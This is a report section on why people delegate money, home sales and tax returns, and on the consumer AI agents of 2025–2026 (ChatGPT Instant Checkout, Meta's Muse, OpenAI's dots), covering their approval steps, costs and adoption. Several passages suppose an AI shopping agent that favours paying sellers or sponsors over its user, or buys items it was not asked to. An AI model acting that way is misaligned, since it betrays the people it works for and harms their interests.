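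The owner of an index fund still has to decide how to divide money between shares and safer bonds. With a target-date fund, the managers make that decision as well. The saver picks a fund with a year in its name, such as 2055, close to the year they expect to retire. The fund starts mostly in shares and moves into bonds as that year approaches, on a schedule the managers set in advance.

These funds held $4.8 trillion at the end of 2025, 20.3% more than a year before, though Morningstar's *Target-Date Strategies* (2026) attributes most of the increase to the rising stock market. PLANSPONSOR's *Target-Date Assets Broke $5T in 2025* (2026) gives $5.2 trillion with the versions that large employers commission for their own staff. (Many target-date funds hold index funds, so the two sets of assets overlap.)

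Many savers in target-date funds never chose them. Under default enrolment, an employer puts new staff into the pension plan unless they object, and invests their contributions in a fund it has picked. 401(k) Specialist's *Target Date Fund Assets Surge to $4.8T as CITs Gain Market Share* (2026) describes target-date funds as the default retirement investment. Workers can therefore invest in one without giving anyone instructions, comparing funds or knowing the fund's name.

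Savers also tend to stay in target-date funds. Among those who had all of their plan savings in these funds at the end of 2016, most still did throughout the next six years, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute and Investment Company Institute's *New Research Finds Strong Target Date Fund Retention Among Retirement Investors* (2026). They may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Either way, savers who could have taken control with a few clicks left trillions of dollars for someone else to manage. This counts against the view that people will generally insist on making their own decisions, but it is weak evidence that they actively want to delegate, since their employers made the choice.

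### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Robo-advisers, which came to public notice in the 2010s, offer a similar service directly to individuals. A customer answers questions about their age, their goals, when they will need the money and how they feel about losses. The program uses the answers to set a level of risk and calculate a mix of funds that suits it.

Most such programs build on a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, as D’Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, explain. The method weighs the expected return of a portfolio against its variance, a measure of how widely the return is likely to swing. In a common textbook version, the program picks the mix with the highest score:

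- Score = *R* − (*A* / 2) × *V*

Here *R* is the expected return, *V* is the variance and *A* is the customer's dislike of risk, which the program estimates from the questionnaire. If the portfolio contains only a share fund and a bond fund, and *x* is the fraction in shares, then:

- *R* = *x* × *r* + (1 − *x*) × *q*
- *V* = (*x* × *s*)² + ((1 − *x*) × *u*)² + 2 × *x* × (1 − *x*) × *c* × *s* × *u*

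The expected returns on shares and bonds are *r* and *q*, and their volatilities, or typical yearly swings, are *s* and *u*. The correlation *c* measures how closely the two move together. When *c* is low, a bad year for one fund is often not a bad year for the other, so a mixture swings less than the weighted average of *s* and *u*.

Suppose the program uses an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 16% for shares, an expected return of 4% and a volatility of 6% for bonds, and a correlation of 0.1 between the two (all invented figures). For a customer with *A* = 2, the best mix has 65% in shares. For a more cautious customer with *A* = 4, it has 37% in shares.

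The estimates are the weak point, because a small error in an expected return or a correlation can change the result a lot. Programs commonly use "shrinkage" to pull extreme estimates towards more ordinary values, though firms keep the details private.

The program then buys the funds and maintains the mix. Say the first customer invests $10,000, with $6,500 in shares, and shares rise by 20% while bonds stay level. The shares are now worth $7,800, or 69% of the portfolio. To bring shares back to 65%, the program sells $455 worth and buys bonds. Some services also sell funds that have lost value to cut the customer's tax bill, which is tedious to do by hand.

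Vanguard's service, which combines software with human advisers, charged at most 0.30% of assets a year, according to *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*. Human advisers have typically charged about 1%. On savings of $50,000, Vanguard's fee would be at most $150 a year, compared with about $500 for a human adviser.

### Who gained from an optimizer in India

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi studied a program that an Indian brokerage firm gave its clients in July 2015. It loaded the shares a client already owned, considered up to 15 other widely traded ones, and used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the best return for its risk. It displayed the client's current portfolio beside the proposed one, and the client could then place all the necessary trades with one click.

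The click was an approval step, and the program did nothing further until the client came back. The median user ran it once. It was therefore closer to a convenient specialized tool than to a robo-adviser that manages an account for years.

Users resembled non-users in age, sex and experience, but they had more money with the firm and traded more, averaging 186 trades against 122. The results depended on how many stocks they owned beforehand. Clients with one or two stocks roughly doubled that number on average, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, paid more in trading fees and earned no more than before. All groups became less prone to some common errors. The tendency to sell winning stocks and keep losing ones fell by about 30%.

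Even among clients who held shares in one or two companies, only about 38% held shares in more companies after they were offered the advice. These clients had the greatest need for it, but most either ignored it or followed it without adding a company, although following it took one click. An agent with standing permission to trade would have made the trades for them.

On certain days, the firm's human advisers phoned clients to promote the program. The researchers used the firm's telephone records to compare clients who answered and used the program during the call with clients who missed the call. They chose this method because a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, since clients might have tried the program just when they were planning to change their investments anyway.

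Most of the findings held up, although the drop in volatility disappeared in the 2018 working paper. The published version, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), reports lower volatility for undiversified clients and some reduction for the rest. The comparison is flawed because the first group had agreed to use the program, whereas the people who missed the call must have included some who would have refused. Willingness to try the program could explain part of the difference.

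The clients who gained were those who had chosen worst on their own. This fits the prediction by Shahidi and colleagues that buyers will want agents where they would choose badly alone. But clients who were already more active and successful investors were the most likely to adopt the program, so the people who would benefit most from an agent may not seek one.

### Why large firms closed their robo-advisers

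In 2001 Barber and Odean predicted that investors with simple finances would use cheap online advice, those with complicated finances would go to human advisers equipped with better software, and the wealthy would keep their personal service. They expected advisers to defend their fees by adding help with tax, insurance and inheritance. These predictions have held up well, except that online advice has remained a fairly small business.

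At the end of 2017 Betterment, the largest of the new firms, managed about $12 billion for 306,000 customers, an average of $39,000 each. A fee of 0.30% on that average would bring in about $118 a year per customer, which has to cover advertising, customer service and all other expenses. By April 2024 Betterment had grown to $45 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman strikes deal to exit robo business* (2024). That is 3% of what Merrill's clients had with the firm in 1999.

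Industry-wide totals for automated and human advice are hard to compare because hybrid services such as Vanguard's can count as either, and large brokers hold both advised and self-directed money. Human advisers are not in decline, however. American wealth managers' assets grew by 12.5% in 2025, according to research by the investment firm Natixis reported in *Advisors project steady AUM growth* (Almazora, 2026), though rising share prices probably accounted for much of that growth.

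Several large firms gave up their automated investment services. JPMorgan announced in December 2023 that it would close its Automated Investing service. American Banker's *JPMorgan shuttering robo-advisor citing low profits* (2023) reports that the bank planned to convert the accounts into self-directed ones, so customers who had paid to have their investments managed would have to manage them themselves or move elsewhere. A few months later, Goldman Sachs agreed to transfer its Marcus Invest customers to Betterment.

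David Goldstone, an analyst quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *JPMorgan to Unplug Its Robo-Advisor, Citing Weak Demand* (2023), thought that Vanguard, Schwab, Betterment and Wealthfront had enough customers to last and that most other robo-advisers did not. Joshua Brown, who has an interest in the matter because he runs a firm of human advisers, argued instead that people want personal attention and that somebody has to pay for it. Other firms have acted on the same belief. *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the broker, known for its local branches, entered the robo-adviser market in August 2026 with a service that relies on its branch advisers.

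### What kind of delegate won

The largest gains in assets went to funds that do one thing, charge little and follow a rule anyone can look up. Two simple positions about AI agents fit this record poorly. One is that people generally prefer to keep control, but index and target-date funds grew large in the same decades that trading for oneself became almost free. The other is that people generally want a capable agent to run their affairs, which should have favored managers with wide discretion.

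Those features keep the fee small, leave the investor little to explain or check, and limit how badly the manager can behave. An index fund can lose half its value in a crash, but its manager can't secretly bet the savings on one company. A general AI agent with access to the same account would need a comparable safeguard, such as hard limits on what it may buy.

The features occur together, so the record doesn't show how much each one mattered. Index funds also never competed with a cheap general agent, because none existed. The nearest thing was a human adviser who handled investments, tax, insurance and difficult inheritances, and people with enough money have kept paying for one.

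Low fees, a narrow task and fixed rules were not enough to keep JPMorgan's robo-adviser open either. Target-date funds do much the same job, holding a mix of shares and bonds to suit the customer's age and adjusting it over time. The biggest difference is how they get customers. A firm running a robo-adviser has to find each customer and persuade them to fill in a questionnaire, while an employer can enrol a whole workforce in a target-date fund at once.

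## Home sales and tax returns, where paid intermediaries remained

Americans have been able to browse homes for sale on public websites since the 1990s, and tax preparation software is even older. Yet few people sell a home without an agent, and more than half of taxpayers still pay someone to prepare their return. A home seller's agent can cost 400 times the $30 fee in the routine flight example, so public information and a high fee are evidently not enough to make people do the work themselves.

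### What a seller gets from an agent

Owners sold 5% of American homes without an agent in 2025, the lowest share on record, according to the annual survey by the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the agents' trade association (RISMedia, 2025). Half of these owners already knew the buyer, so only about one in 40 home sales was made on the open market without an agent. Florida Realtors (2025), a state association of agents, reports that 40% of owners who sold without an agent did not actively market their homes.

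Sellers have traditionally paid a commission of 5% to 6% of the price, which their agent shares with the buyer's agent, according to Michigan Public (2025). On a $400,000 home, 6% comes to $24,000. An owner who sells alone often saves only half of this, because most still pay the buyer's agent, as a survey by Clever Real Estate found. (Clever matches sellers with agents, so it has an interest in some of its other findings, such as that 43% of these owners admitted to legal mistakes and 47% said the process had brought them to tears.)

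Suppose the owner of that home spends 80 hours on the sale and values each hour at $30. That time is worth $2,400 and saves $12,000, a gain of $9,600. The gain is 2.4% of the price, so it disappears if the owner sells for 2.4% less than an agent would have.

In Madison, Wisconsin, owners could advertise on the website FSBOMadison.com instead of the multiple listing service (MLS), the database that agents share. Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2007), in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, found no evidence that the MLS got sellers a significantly higher price. Homes on the MLS did sell faster and were more likely to sell. Owners who chose the website may have been unusually patient or good at haggling, in which case a typical seller would do worse there. But a seller in no hurry seems to have been paying the agent mainly for speed and a surer sale.

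The owners' site reached a stable share of the Madison market within two years. Mims (2010), in *The Superfluousness of Realtors*, reports that Nevo expected such sites and the MLS to coexist because people want different things. Fifteen years later, sales without an agent still occur but are rare.

Real estate agents do appear to know how to get a higher price. NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* describes a study of 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 homes owned by agents, by the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson. After allowing for location, features and condition, they found that the agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more than their clients' homes and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer.

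The commission gives agents a reason to treat clients' homes differently from their own. A seller's agent typically received 3% of the price, gave half to the firm and kept 1.5%. On a $300,000 home, holding out for another 3.7% brings in $11,100, but the agent's share is about $167. Another week and a half of showing the home can easily cost the agent more than that, so the agent does better if the client accepts the earlier offer. An agent who owns the home keeps most of the $11,100. Some of the gap may have other causes, since agents may buy better homes than the records show or be under less pressure to move.

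The client sees a quick sale and never learns what price the home would have fetched after ten more days on the market. A buyer faces the same loyalty problem with an AI agent that may favour a sponsor, although nobody had to pay the real estate agent to be disloyal.

### Commissions after the 2024 settlement

Until 2024, sellers' agents advertised the buyer's agent's commission in the MLS, and many buyers never discussed it. NAR then agreed to pay $418 million to settle a lawsuit over commissions and changed its rules. Since August 2024, agents have had to keep those offers out of the MLS. Offerpad's *Two Years After the Commission Shakeup, Real Estate Fees Went Up* (2026) explains that a buyer must also sign an agreement that sets the agent's fee, caps it and describes it as negotiable. Brobeck, a consumer advocate quoted by Fortune (2024), expected fees to fall gradually to a base rate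 of 1% to 1.5% for each side, with extra charges for particular services.

Buyer's agent commissions have not fallen since the National Association of Realtors (NAR) settlement. The average was 2.36% in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.42% a year later, according to Redfin's *The Average Buyer’s Agent Commission has Risen Slightly*. On a $400,000 home, the increase is $240. Inman's *Buyer's Agent Commissions Rebound In Wake Of Settlement* (2025) links the rebound to a slow market, which gave buyers more leverage over sellers. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Finds NAR Settlement Has Not Delivered Lower Costs* (2026), which draws on a survey of housing counselors, also finds that costs have not fallen.

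Airlines could stop paying travel agents because, as Delta found, they lost no business when they paid less. Someone selling one house is in a much weaker position. Buyers who have only just saved enough for a deposit may be unable to pay an agent as well, so a seller who refuses to cover the fee may lose them. The settlement made the fee visible, but that alone neither lowered it nor led buyers to go without an agent.

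Competition among real estate agents has not lowered their commissions. Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) find that low barriers to entry and fixed commission rates leave inexperienced agents with a large share of the market, especially after a boom in house prices. When new agents can earn the usual rate, a boom attracts more agents instead of lowering what each one charges.

### Why Zillow stopped buying homes

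Zillow, a home-listings website, offered sellers a way to avoid the process altogether. From 2018, its Zillow Offers business used software to estimate a home's value, bought it from the owner, repaired it and put it back on the market. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It lost about $304 million on the program that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It closed the business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

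Chief executive Rich Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Zillow had to predict what each home would sell for after repairs, but it found prices more than six months ahead too hard to forecast, as ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports. The market was also slowing. Annual growth in the number of sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, where Zillow seems to have been most active, fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures in Fortune (2021). Zillow had meanwhile added more than 6,600 homes to its stock in three months, and it decided the business would need too much capital.

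Owners could also choose which offers to accept, which made pricing errors more expensive. An owner who knew that the basement flooded would take an offer that didn't account for it, while an owner whose home was worth more than the software's estimate could refuse and hire an agent. Even if the estimates were right on average, the buyer would therefore tend to overpay for the homes it bought.

Zillow bought the homes itself instead of selling them on their owners' behalf, so its losses are poor evidence about whether owners would let a program manage a sale. A program that sells a home for a fee doesn't need to own the home or bet on its price six months later. The owner would keep the risk that the price falls, as with a human agent.

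### Who prepares American tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received 154.9 million electronic returns in 2025. Tax professionals sent 87.9 million (57%), and people who prepared their own sent 67.1 million (43%), according to the IRS's *Filing season statistics for week ending Dec. 26, 2025*. People who file for themselves typically use a specialized tool such as TurboTax. They enter the facts in response to its questions and submit the return, and the software does the arithmetic.

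General chatbots have barely changed these shares. By May 8, 2026, professionals had sent 53.4% of the year's electronic returns, compared with 53.7% at the same point in 2025, according to IRS's *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026). (Both figures are below 57% because many of the professionals' returns arrive later in the year.)

Many paid tax preparers are not experts. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) counts about 870,000 registered preparers, of whom roughly 575,000 have no professional credential. In most states, anyone can prepare returns for pay. GAO earlier estimated that 60% of paid preparers' returns for 2006 to 2009 contained errors, compared with 50% of returns that taxpayers prepared themselves. During 19 undercover visits in 2014, preparers made errors that resulted in refunds from $52 too little to $3,718 too much.

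These figures are old, and the error rate could be higher because people with complicated finances may be more likely to hire a preparer. Still, the figures give little reason to think that paying a preparer gets customers a more accurate return. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Increase Awareness of the Need for IRS Oversight* finds that preparers without credentials disproportionately serve people on lower incomes. For 2022, these preparers completed about 82% of the paid-preparer returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low-paid workers.

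### Returns that arrive filled in

In some countries, many people leave their tax returns to the tax authority instead of preparing them or hiring someone. Sweden's tax agency collects figures from employers and banks, fills in the return and asks the taxpayer to approve it, which can take a single text message. In Denmark and Norway, a wage earner who agrees with the figures generally doesn't have to reply. Taxpayers pay no fee and have to explain hardly anything, because the tax authority already has most of the information. But it may not know about every deduction, so a taxpayer who never checks can overpay.

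Americans choose between preparing their own tax returns and paying someone else to do it, so we can't tell from their choices how many would rather do neither. A wage earner who uses TurboTax may not want control over the return. Filling in American returns automatically would be harder because some credits depend on facts that employers and banks don't report, such as where a child lived.

Direct File, which the IRS introduced as a pilot in 2024, was less ambitious, since people still prepared their own returns, on a free government website. Its users largely reviewed it positively, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s 'big, beautiful bill' directs Treasury to find a replacement* (2025). The Elizabeth Hospice's *IRS Ends Direct File Program* (2025), a tax note for the charity's donors, reports that people used it to file over 140,000 returns in 2024 and 296,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure is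 only about one return in 560.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished Direct File, but the final law only ordered the U.S. Treasury (2025) to study private services that would be free for up to 70% of taxpayers and report which kind of service taxpayers preferred. Quartz's *The IRS won't offer Direct File for next year's tax season* reports that the IRS then told participating states that Direct File would not be available in 2026 and had no future launch date. IBFD's *US Treasury Ends Direct File Among States, Restoring Prior Free File Option* gives the Treasury's reasons as low participation and a cost of $41 million, or $138 a return. However, only people in participating states could use the site, and the cost per return would probably have fallen with more users.

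Adam Ruben of the Economic Security Project, quoted in Route Fifty's *Direct File won't happen in 2026, IRS tells states* (2025), accused the administration of sabotaging Direct File at the urging of companies that sell tax software. The National Taxpayers Union welcomes the closure of Direct File in *A Better Way Forward on Tax Filing* and would rather strengthen Free File, a partnership in which software companies let most Americans file for free. Only 3% of eligible taxpayers have used Free File in recent years, and some of the companies steered people who qualified towards paid products. Nina Olson, a former National Taxpayer Advocate, warns in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) that taxpayers without a government option are exposed to this kind of upselling.

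### Which of the reasons AI would remove

People hire agents to sell their homes partly because so much money is at stake. A 3% mistake on a $400,000 sale costs $12,000. The stakes explain less about why people pay tax preparers, since the average refund in 2025 was $3,167 and many returns are simple. AI doesn't change the stakes, but an AI agent with a long record of good sales could make a costly mistake less likely.

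AI can remedy inexperience more easily. The median first-time buyer is now 40 and the median repeat buyer is 62, so few people get much practice. Han (2026) reports in *NAR 2026 member profile shows Realtors more experienced* that the typical NAR member has 13 years of experience and took part in nine transactions in 2025, counting each side of a deal separately. A program could draw on records of far more sales. People file tax returns every year but may still never learn the rules that apply to them.

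Taxpayers remain liable for their returns even when they pay someone to prepare them. If a preparer understates the tax, the taxpayer may owe the difference and a penalty. The preparer may also face a penalty, but that doesn't repay the taxpayer. People may still hire preparers because it makes them feel safer, or because they want someone to blame. Improving an AI model wouldn't settle who pays for its errors, though the company selling it could promise to cover them.

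The source of the fee matters mainly in home sales. Sellers pay the commission out of the proceeds, and buyers get no separate bill when the seller pays their agent. Taxpayers still hire preparers even though they pay them directly, so hidden fees can't be the general explanation for why paid intermediaries remained. A company whose AI agent sold homes for a flat fee would have no reason to hurry clients into accepting low offers, unless it made money in some other way from quick sales. But the seller might still have to pay the buyer's agent.

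Licensing rules and control of listings protect estate agents more than tax preparers. States require a licence to sell other people's homes for pay, and agents control the MLS. The Consumer Federation of America also warns about "pocket listings", homes that agents market privately, which an outside program might never find. In tax, the IRS tried in 2011 to make all paid preparers pass a test, but a court ruled in 2014 that it lacked the authority. An AI company therefore faces fewer legal obstacles to preparing returns than to selling homes. Most tax customers also have a simple goal, which is a correct return with the lowest tax they legally owe. If customers stay with human intermediaries mainly because software has not been competent enough, tax preparers should lose business to AI well before estate agents do.

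## AI agents offered to consumers in 2025 and 2026

When travel agents and tax preparers lost customers to websites, nobody was selling a cheap assistant that would take on any errand. OpenAI released an early one, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a program that navigated websites on its own computer, and one sample request was to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. More than a year later, agents were popular with programmers but had "yet to catch on widely", according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026).

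### A "Buy" button inside a chat

OpenAI opened Instant Checkout to American ChatGPT users on September 29, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), when a shopper asked for, say, the best running shoes under $100, ChatGPT listed products from across the web. If the seller took part in Instant Checkout, the shopper could press "Buy" and confirm the order, address and card. ChatGPT passed these details to the seller, which accepted or declined the order, took payment through its usual processor and sent the goods. The payment authorization covered only that seller and that amount. Sellers paid a small fee on each sale, and shoppers paid no fee.

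OpenAI described this as a step in "agentic commerce". The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called the term premature, because a human still found the product and clicked the button. In the comparison at the start of this report, Instant Checkout saved the minute or two it takes to type in an address and a card number. Shoppers still had to read the list and choose the shoes, which is most of the work. Its sales are therefore poor evidence of whether people will delegate shopping to an agent, but they do show whether people will finish a purchase in a general product when the shop has a website built for the purpose.

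OpenAI said that it ranked products purely by relevance and did not favor those with Instant Checkout. But when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, availability and quality. A merchant who paid OpenAI's fee could therefore appear above one who sold the same product and did not pay. OpenAI said it did this to give users a better experience. Travel agents' reservation systems had also used ranking criteria that looked neutral but helped the systems' owners.

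At launch, the button worked only for single-item purchases from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. OpenAI promised that more than a million merchants who use Shopify's software would follow soon. Six months later, Shopify instead announced that millions of its merchants could now sell through AI chats but would keep the checkout on their own sites, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*.

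### Why shoppers left the chat to pay

Walmart also sold some of its products through Instant Checkout. Daniel Danker, the executive in charge of its AI products, told *Wired* that these sales were disappointing. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) reports that the share of potential buyers who made a purchase was a third as high for products sold inside the chat as for those that required a click through to Walmart's site.

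That comparison was not an experiment. Walmart offered only some of its products in the chat, and those may have been harder to sell than the rest. The gap also depends on whom Walmart counted. People who have clicked through to a shop's website have already shown more interest than people who have only seen a listing, so comparing those two groups would make the chat look worse than it was.

Danker himself blamed the lack of a basket. He said customers worried that if they paid for each item separately, they would get five boxes instead of one, and many already had other things in their Walmart cart. This is a complaint about an unfinished product, and OpenAI had said it would add baskets later. In October 2025, a senior executive at another large retailer had listed other missing features, including live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and collection from a store.

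Etsy offered millions of items through Instant Checkout but did not see a large volume of sales. This is harder to explain by shoppers wanting to buy several items together, because someone who wants a handmade vase often wants only the vase. Etsy's spokesperson thought ChatGPT was too new as a place to shop. *The Information* reported that OpenAI's staff had reached a similar conclusion, that people used ChatGPT to research products but not to buy them.

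On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that merchants could use their own checkouts while ChatGPT focused on helping people find products. Many retailers already preferred this arrangement. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana, said that retailers want to show customers their other products, and that a retailer that gives up the checkout becomes a supplier of commodities. Walmart put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. Instacart, the grocery delivery company, let people plan their shopping in ChatGPT but had them pay on its website, where it could handle substitutions and changes in stock.

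Some companies' public conclusions also served their own interests. Expedia's Clayton Nelson told Modern Retail that travellers want to plan with AI but book with a trusted brand that will help them if something goes wrong. He may be right, but Expedia earns its money from bookings. The clothing chain Gap made the opposite choice from Walmart in the same week, letting people buy its clothes directly in Google's Gemini.

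### Muse and dots

Meta launched its AI agent Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse looks like a text-message thread but is meant to be more proactive than a chatbot and to work for longer at a time. Each user's Muse has its own virtual computer and browser in Meta's data centres, so it can keep comparing prices after the user closes the app. People can also reach it through WhatsApp. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promised that the agent would improve as it learned from conversations.

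OpenAI followed in late September with dots, which are assistants inside ChatGPT. A dot has a cloud computer too, and it can keep working between conversations and use whatever apps its owner connects, as Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) explains. OpenAI first offered dots only with expensive plans, then extended them on December 2 to subscribers of the much cheaper ChatGPT Plus worldwide.

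| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Meta | OpenAI |
| **Price** | Free, with optional subscriptions for heavier use | Included in ChatGPT Plus ($20 a month) and Pro (from $100), but not in the free plan |
| **Typical errands** | Booking travel, shopping, sending emails | Watching bills, hunting for flats, requesting refunds |
| **Buying something** | The user approves each purchase and pays through Link or Shop Pay | US users of Plus and Pro can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet |

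Both are general agents that belong to the customer, which Shahidi and colleagues call "bring-your-own" agents. They are much more like Facebook's M than like Instant Checkout, except that software does the work that M's human contractors did.

Few people bother to do some of these errands themselves, such as looking up the price of a television they already own. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks whether the shop refunds the difference and starts the claim once the owner agrees.

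An agent may also need less instruction if it remembers its user's habits. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse can remember something a user told it once, and can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Meta (2026) claimed that there was "no learning curve", which is bold given that some firms that supply human assistants require customers to take a course in how to use one.

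### What the user still has to approve

Neither product completes a shopping errand entirely on its own, according to its maker. Muse needs permission to send an email or complete a transaction, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026). GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs a separate approval even after the user has connected a shop and saved a card. Users can also view a log of what Muse has done, take over its browser halfway through a task, or let it read their email without letting it send any.

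Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, with a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Muse never receives the real card's number. This protects the shopper if a thief tricks the agent or the agent tries to buy a second pair of shoes, but it doesn't stop the agent from ordering the wrong shoes. GeekRadar points out that the total can be correct for shoes in the wrong size, and the shopper has to notice that before approving the order.

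These products therefore handle the search and the paperwork but leave the decision to the user. That would still save forty minutes on the routine flight in the opening example. But the agent usually shows the approval screen after it has discarded the other options, so the user has as little to compare as Alexa's owners did.

The value of an approval also varies greatly by task. The owner of the television needs a few seconds to approve a $300 refund, because there is little to check and almost nothing to lose. A family approving flights and hotels for a two-week trip has to check dates, airports, baggage, beds and cancellation terms, which could take nearly as long as the booking. Meta and OpenAI have so far required approval for both small and large purchases, so nobody can tell from their users' behavior how many would let an agent buy groceries without approving the purchase.

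### Ten million accounts

Two weeks after its launch, Muse ranked first in Apple's App Store and ChatGPT ranked second, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026). The retail analyst Neil Saunders told CBS that this was an important part of the journey but not yet a tipping point. App Store rankings mainly reflect recent downloads, which put ChatGPT at a disadvantage because most people who wanted it already had it.

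On October 21, six weeks after the launch, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), or about one adult in thirty. That is a fast start for a new kind of product, though Meta could advertise it to billions of people and offered it for free.

The number of Muse accounts does not show how many people use it to buy things. To delegate a purchase, an account's owner has to come back after the first day, connect an email account or a shop, ask for something that costs money, and approve what Muse proposes. Meta does not seem to have published a figure for any of these steps. If Muse's users bought things as rarely as Alexa's owners did by voice in 2018, 10 million accounts would mean only 200,000 buyers. Muse can do far more than Alexa could, so it probably has more buyers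 than that.

OpenAI has published even less about dots. Until December, dots came only with plans for heavy users and businesses, so their early users already relied on AI a great deal. OpenAI described its Pro subscribers to reporters as "really eager early adopters". If those subscribers happily handed over their errands, that would be weak evidence that other people would do the same.

### What an agent costs to run, and who pays

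OpenAI kept dots off the cheaper plan at first because of their running costs. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, called them "compute-heavy" in November and said that wider release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said a month later that it had made one. Dots now send many tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday errands, such as booking a class or ordering groceries.

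Facebook never solved the same problem with M. The cheapest personal plan with a dot fell from $100 a month to $20 in about two months. OpenAI has to fund this, however, and it expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. If OpenAI can't sustain the $20 price, that price is a poor guide to what buyers will eventually pay.

Even $20 a month is a lot for one kind of errand. In the routine flight example, an agent that goes wrong on 10% of trips costs the traveller $25 a trip once there is an approval step, leaving out its fee. Booking on a website costs $40. Each trip therefore saves $15, and a $240 annual subscription would pay for itself after 16 trips. At $1,200 a year it would take 80. Hardly anyone on an ordinary income flies that often, so an agent sold by subscription has to earn its fee from many small errands of different kinds. This favours general agents over a program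 that handles only travel, unless the travel program charges by the booking or gets its money from airlines and hotels. (Someone who already pays for ChatGPT Plus for other reasons gets the dot for nothing extra.)

Meta charges most Muse users nothing, but Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). That is a high bar, because Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.64 billion daily users, or about $18 each, which is $71 a year at that rate. It presumably earns much more from each American user.

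Subscriptions from heavy users could supply part of the money, and commissions on transactions could supply the rest. At an illustrative commission of 2%, a user would have to spend about $3,550 a year through Muse to bring in $71. That is plausible for someone who buys groceries, clothes and holidays through it, but not for someone who uses it only to organize email.

With a commission, Muse would be free to the customer because the seller pays, as travel agents used to be. Meta would also have a reason to prefer sellers who pay more, and to prefer a sale to no sale. Meta says it will not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. That promise protects users' privacy, but an agent can favour a seller without passing any data to an advertiser.

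### What shoppers tell surveys

Three days after Muse appeared, Sataua contrasted it with a survey by *Vogue Business*. Only 31% of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and knew their past purchases. 24% trusted a chatbot's recommendations, and 72% would not share their card details.

The answers vary so much because the questions were about different things. The outsourcing question was about handing over the choice as well as the chore. Muse leaves the choice with the user by coming back for approval, so some of the other 69% might be content to use it. The card question also fits the product badly, because a shopper who would never give a chatbot a card number could still approve one payment through Link, where the agent never sees the number. Another figure from the same survey, 2%, is the share who said that AI consistently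 understood their personal style, not the share who would let it shop.

*Vogue Business* was also asking about fashion and beauty, where more than half of its respondents had never used AI. Clothes are close to the worst case for an agent because many people enjoy shopping for them and few could describe in advance what they want. People would probably be more favourable to an agent that books a flight they take regularly, although a mistaken booking costs more than returning a jumper. Polls about travel must vary for similar reasons. A person can want AI to suggest an itinerary, accept that it might hold a seat, and refuse to let it pay for one, so the results depend heavily on which of these a pollster asks about.

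In the survey, 46% of respondents would withhold their browsing history and 40% their location. Muse's quick briefing depends on this kind of information, so a user who withholds it has to explain more and gets less out of the product than Meta's demonstrations suggest.

Shopping behavior during the 2025 holiday season fits the survey fairly well. Sataua cites Reuters figures showing that visits to American retail websites from AI assistants rose 693% from the year before. The increase started from a low base, and it counts visits, not purchases. Still, it matches what Etsy and OpenAI's staff saw, which was that people asked a general assistant what to buy and then went to the shop to buy it. They were using general AI for self-service, as Frey did when he asked ChatGPT about the rat.

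### United's ban

On November 11, 2026, United Airlines changed its passenger contract to prohibit the use of AI agents to book, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from United. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) describes this as the first such ban by a US airline. United will enforce it through travel agencies and websites that aggregate fares, so an agent cannot avoid the ban by booking elsewhere.

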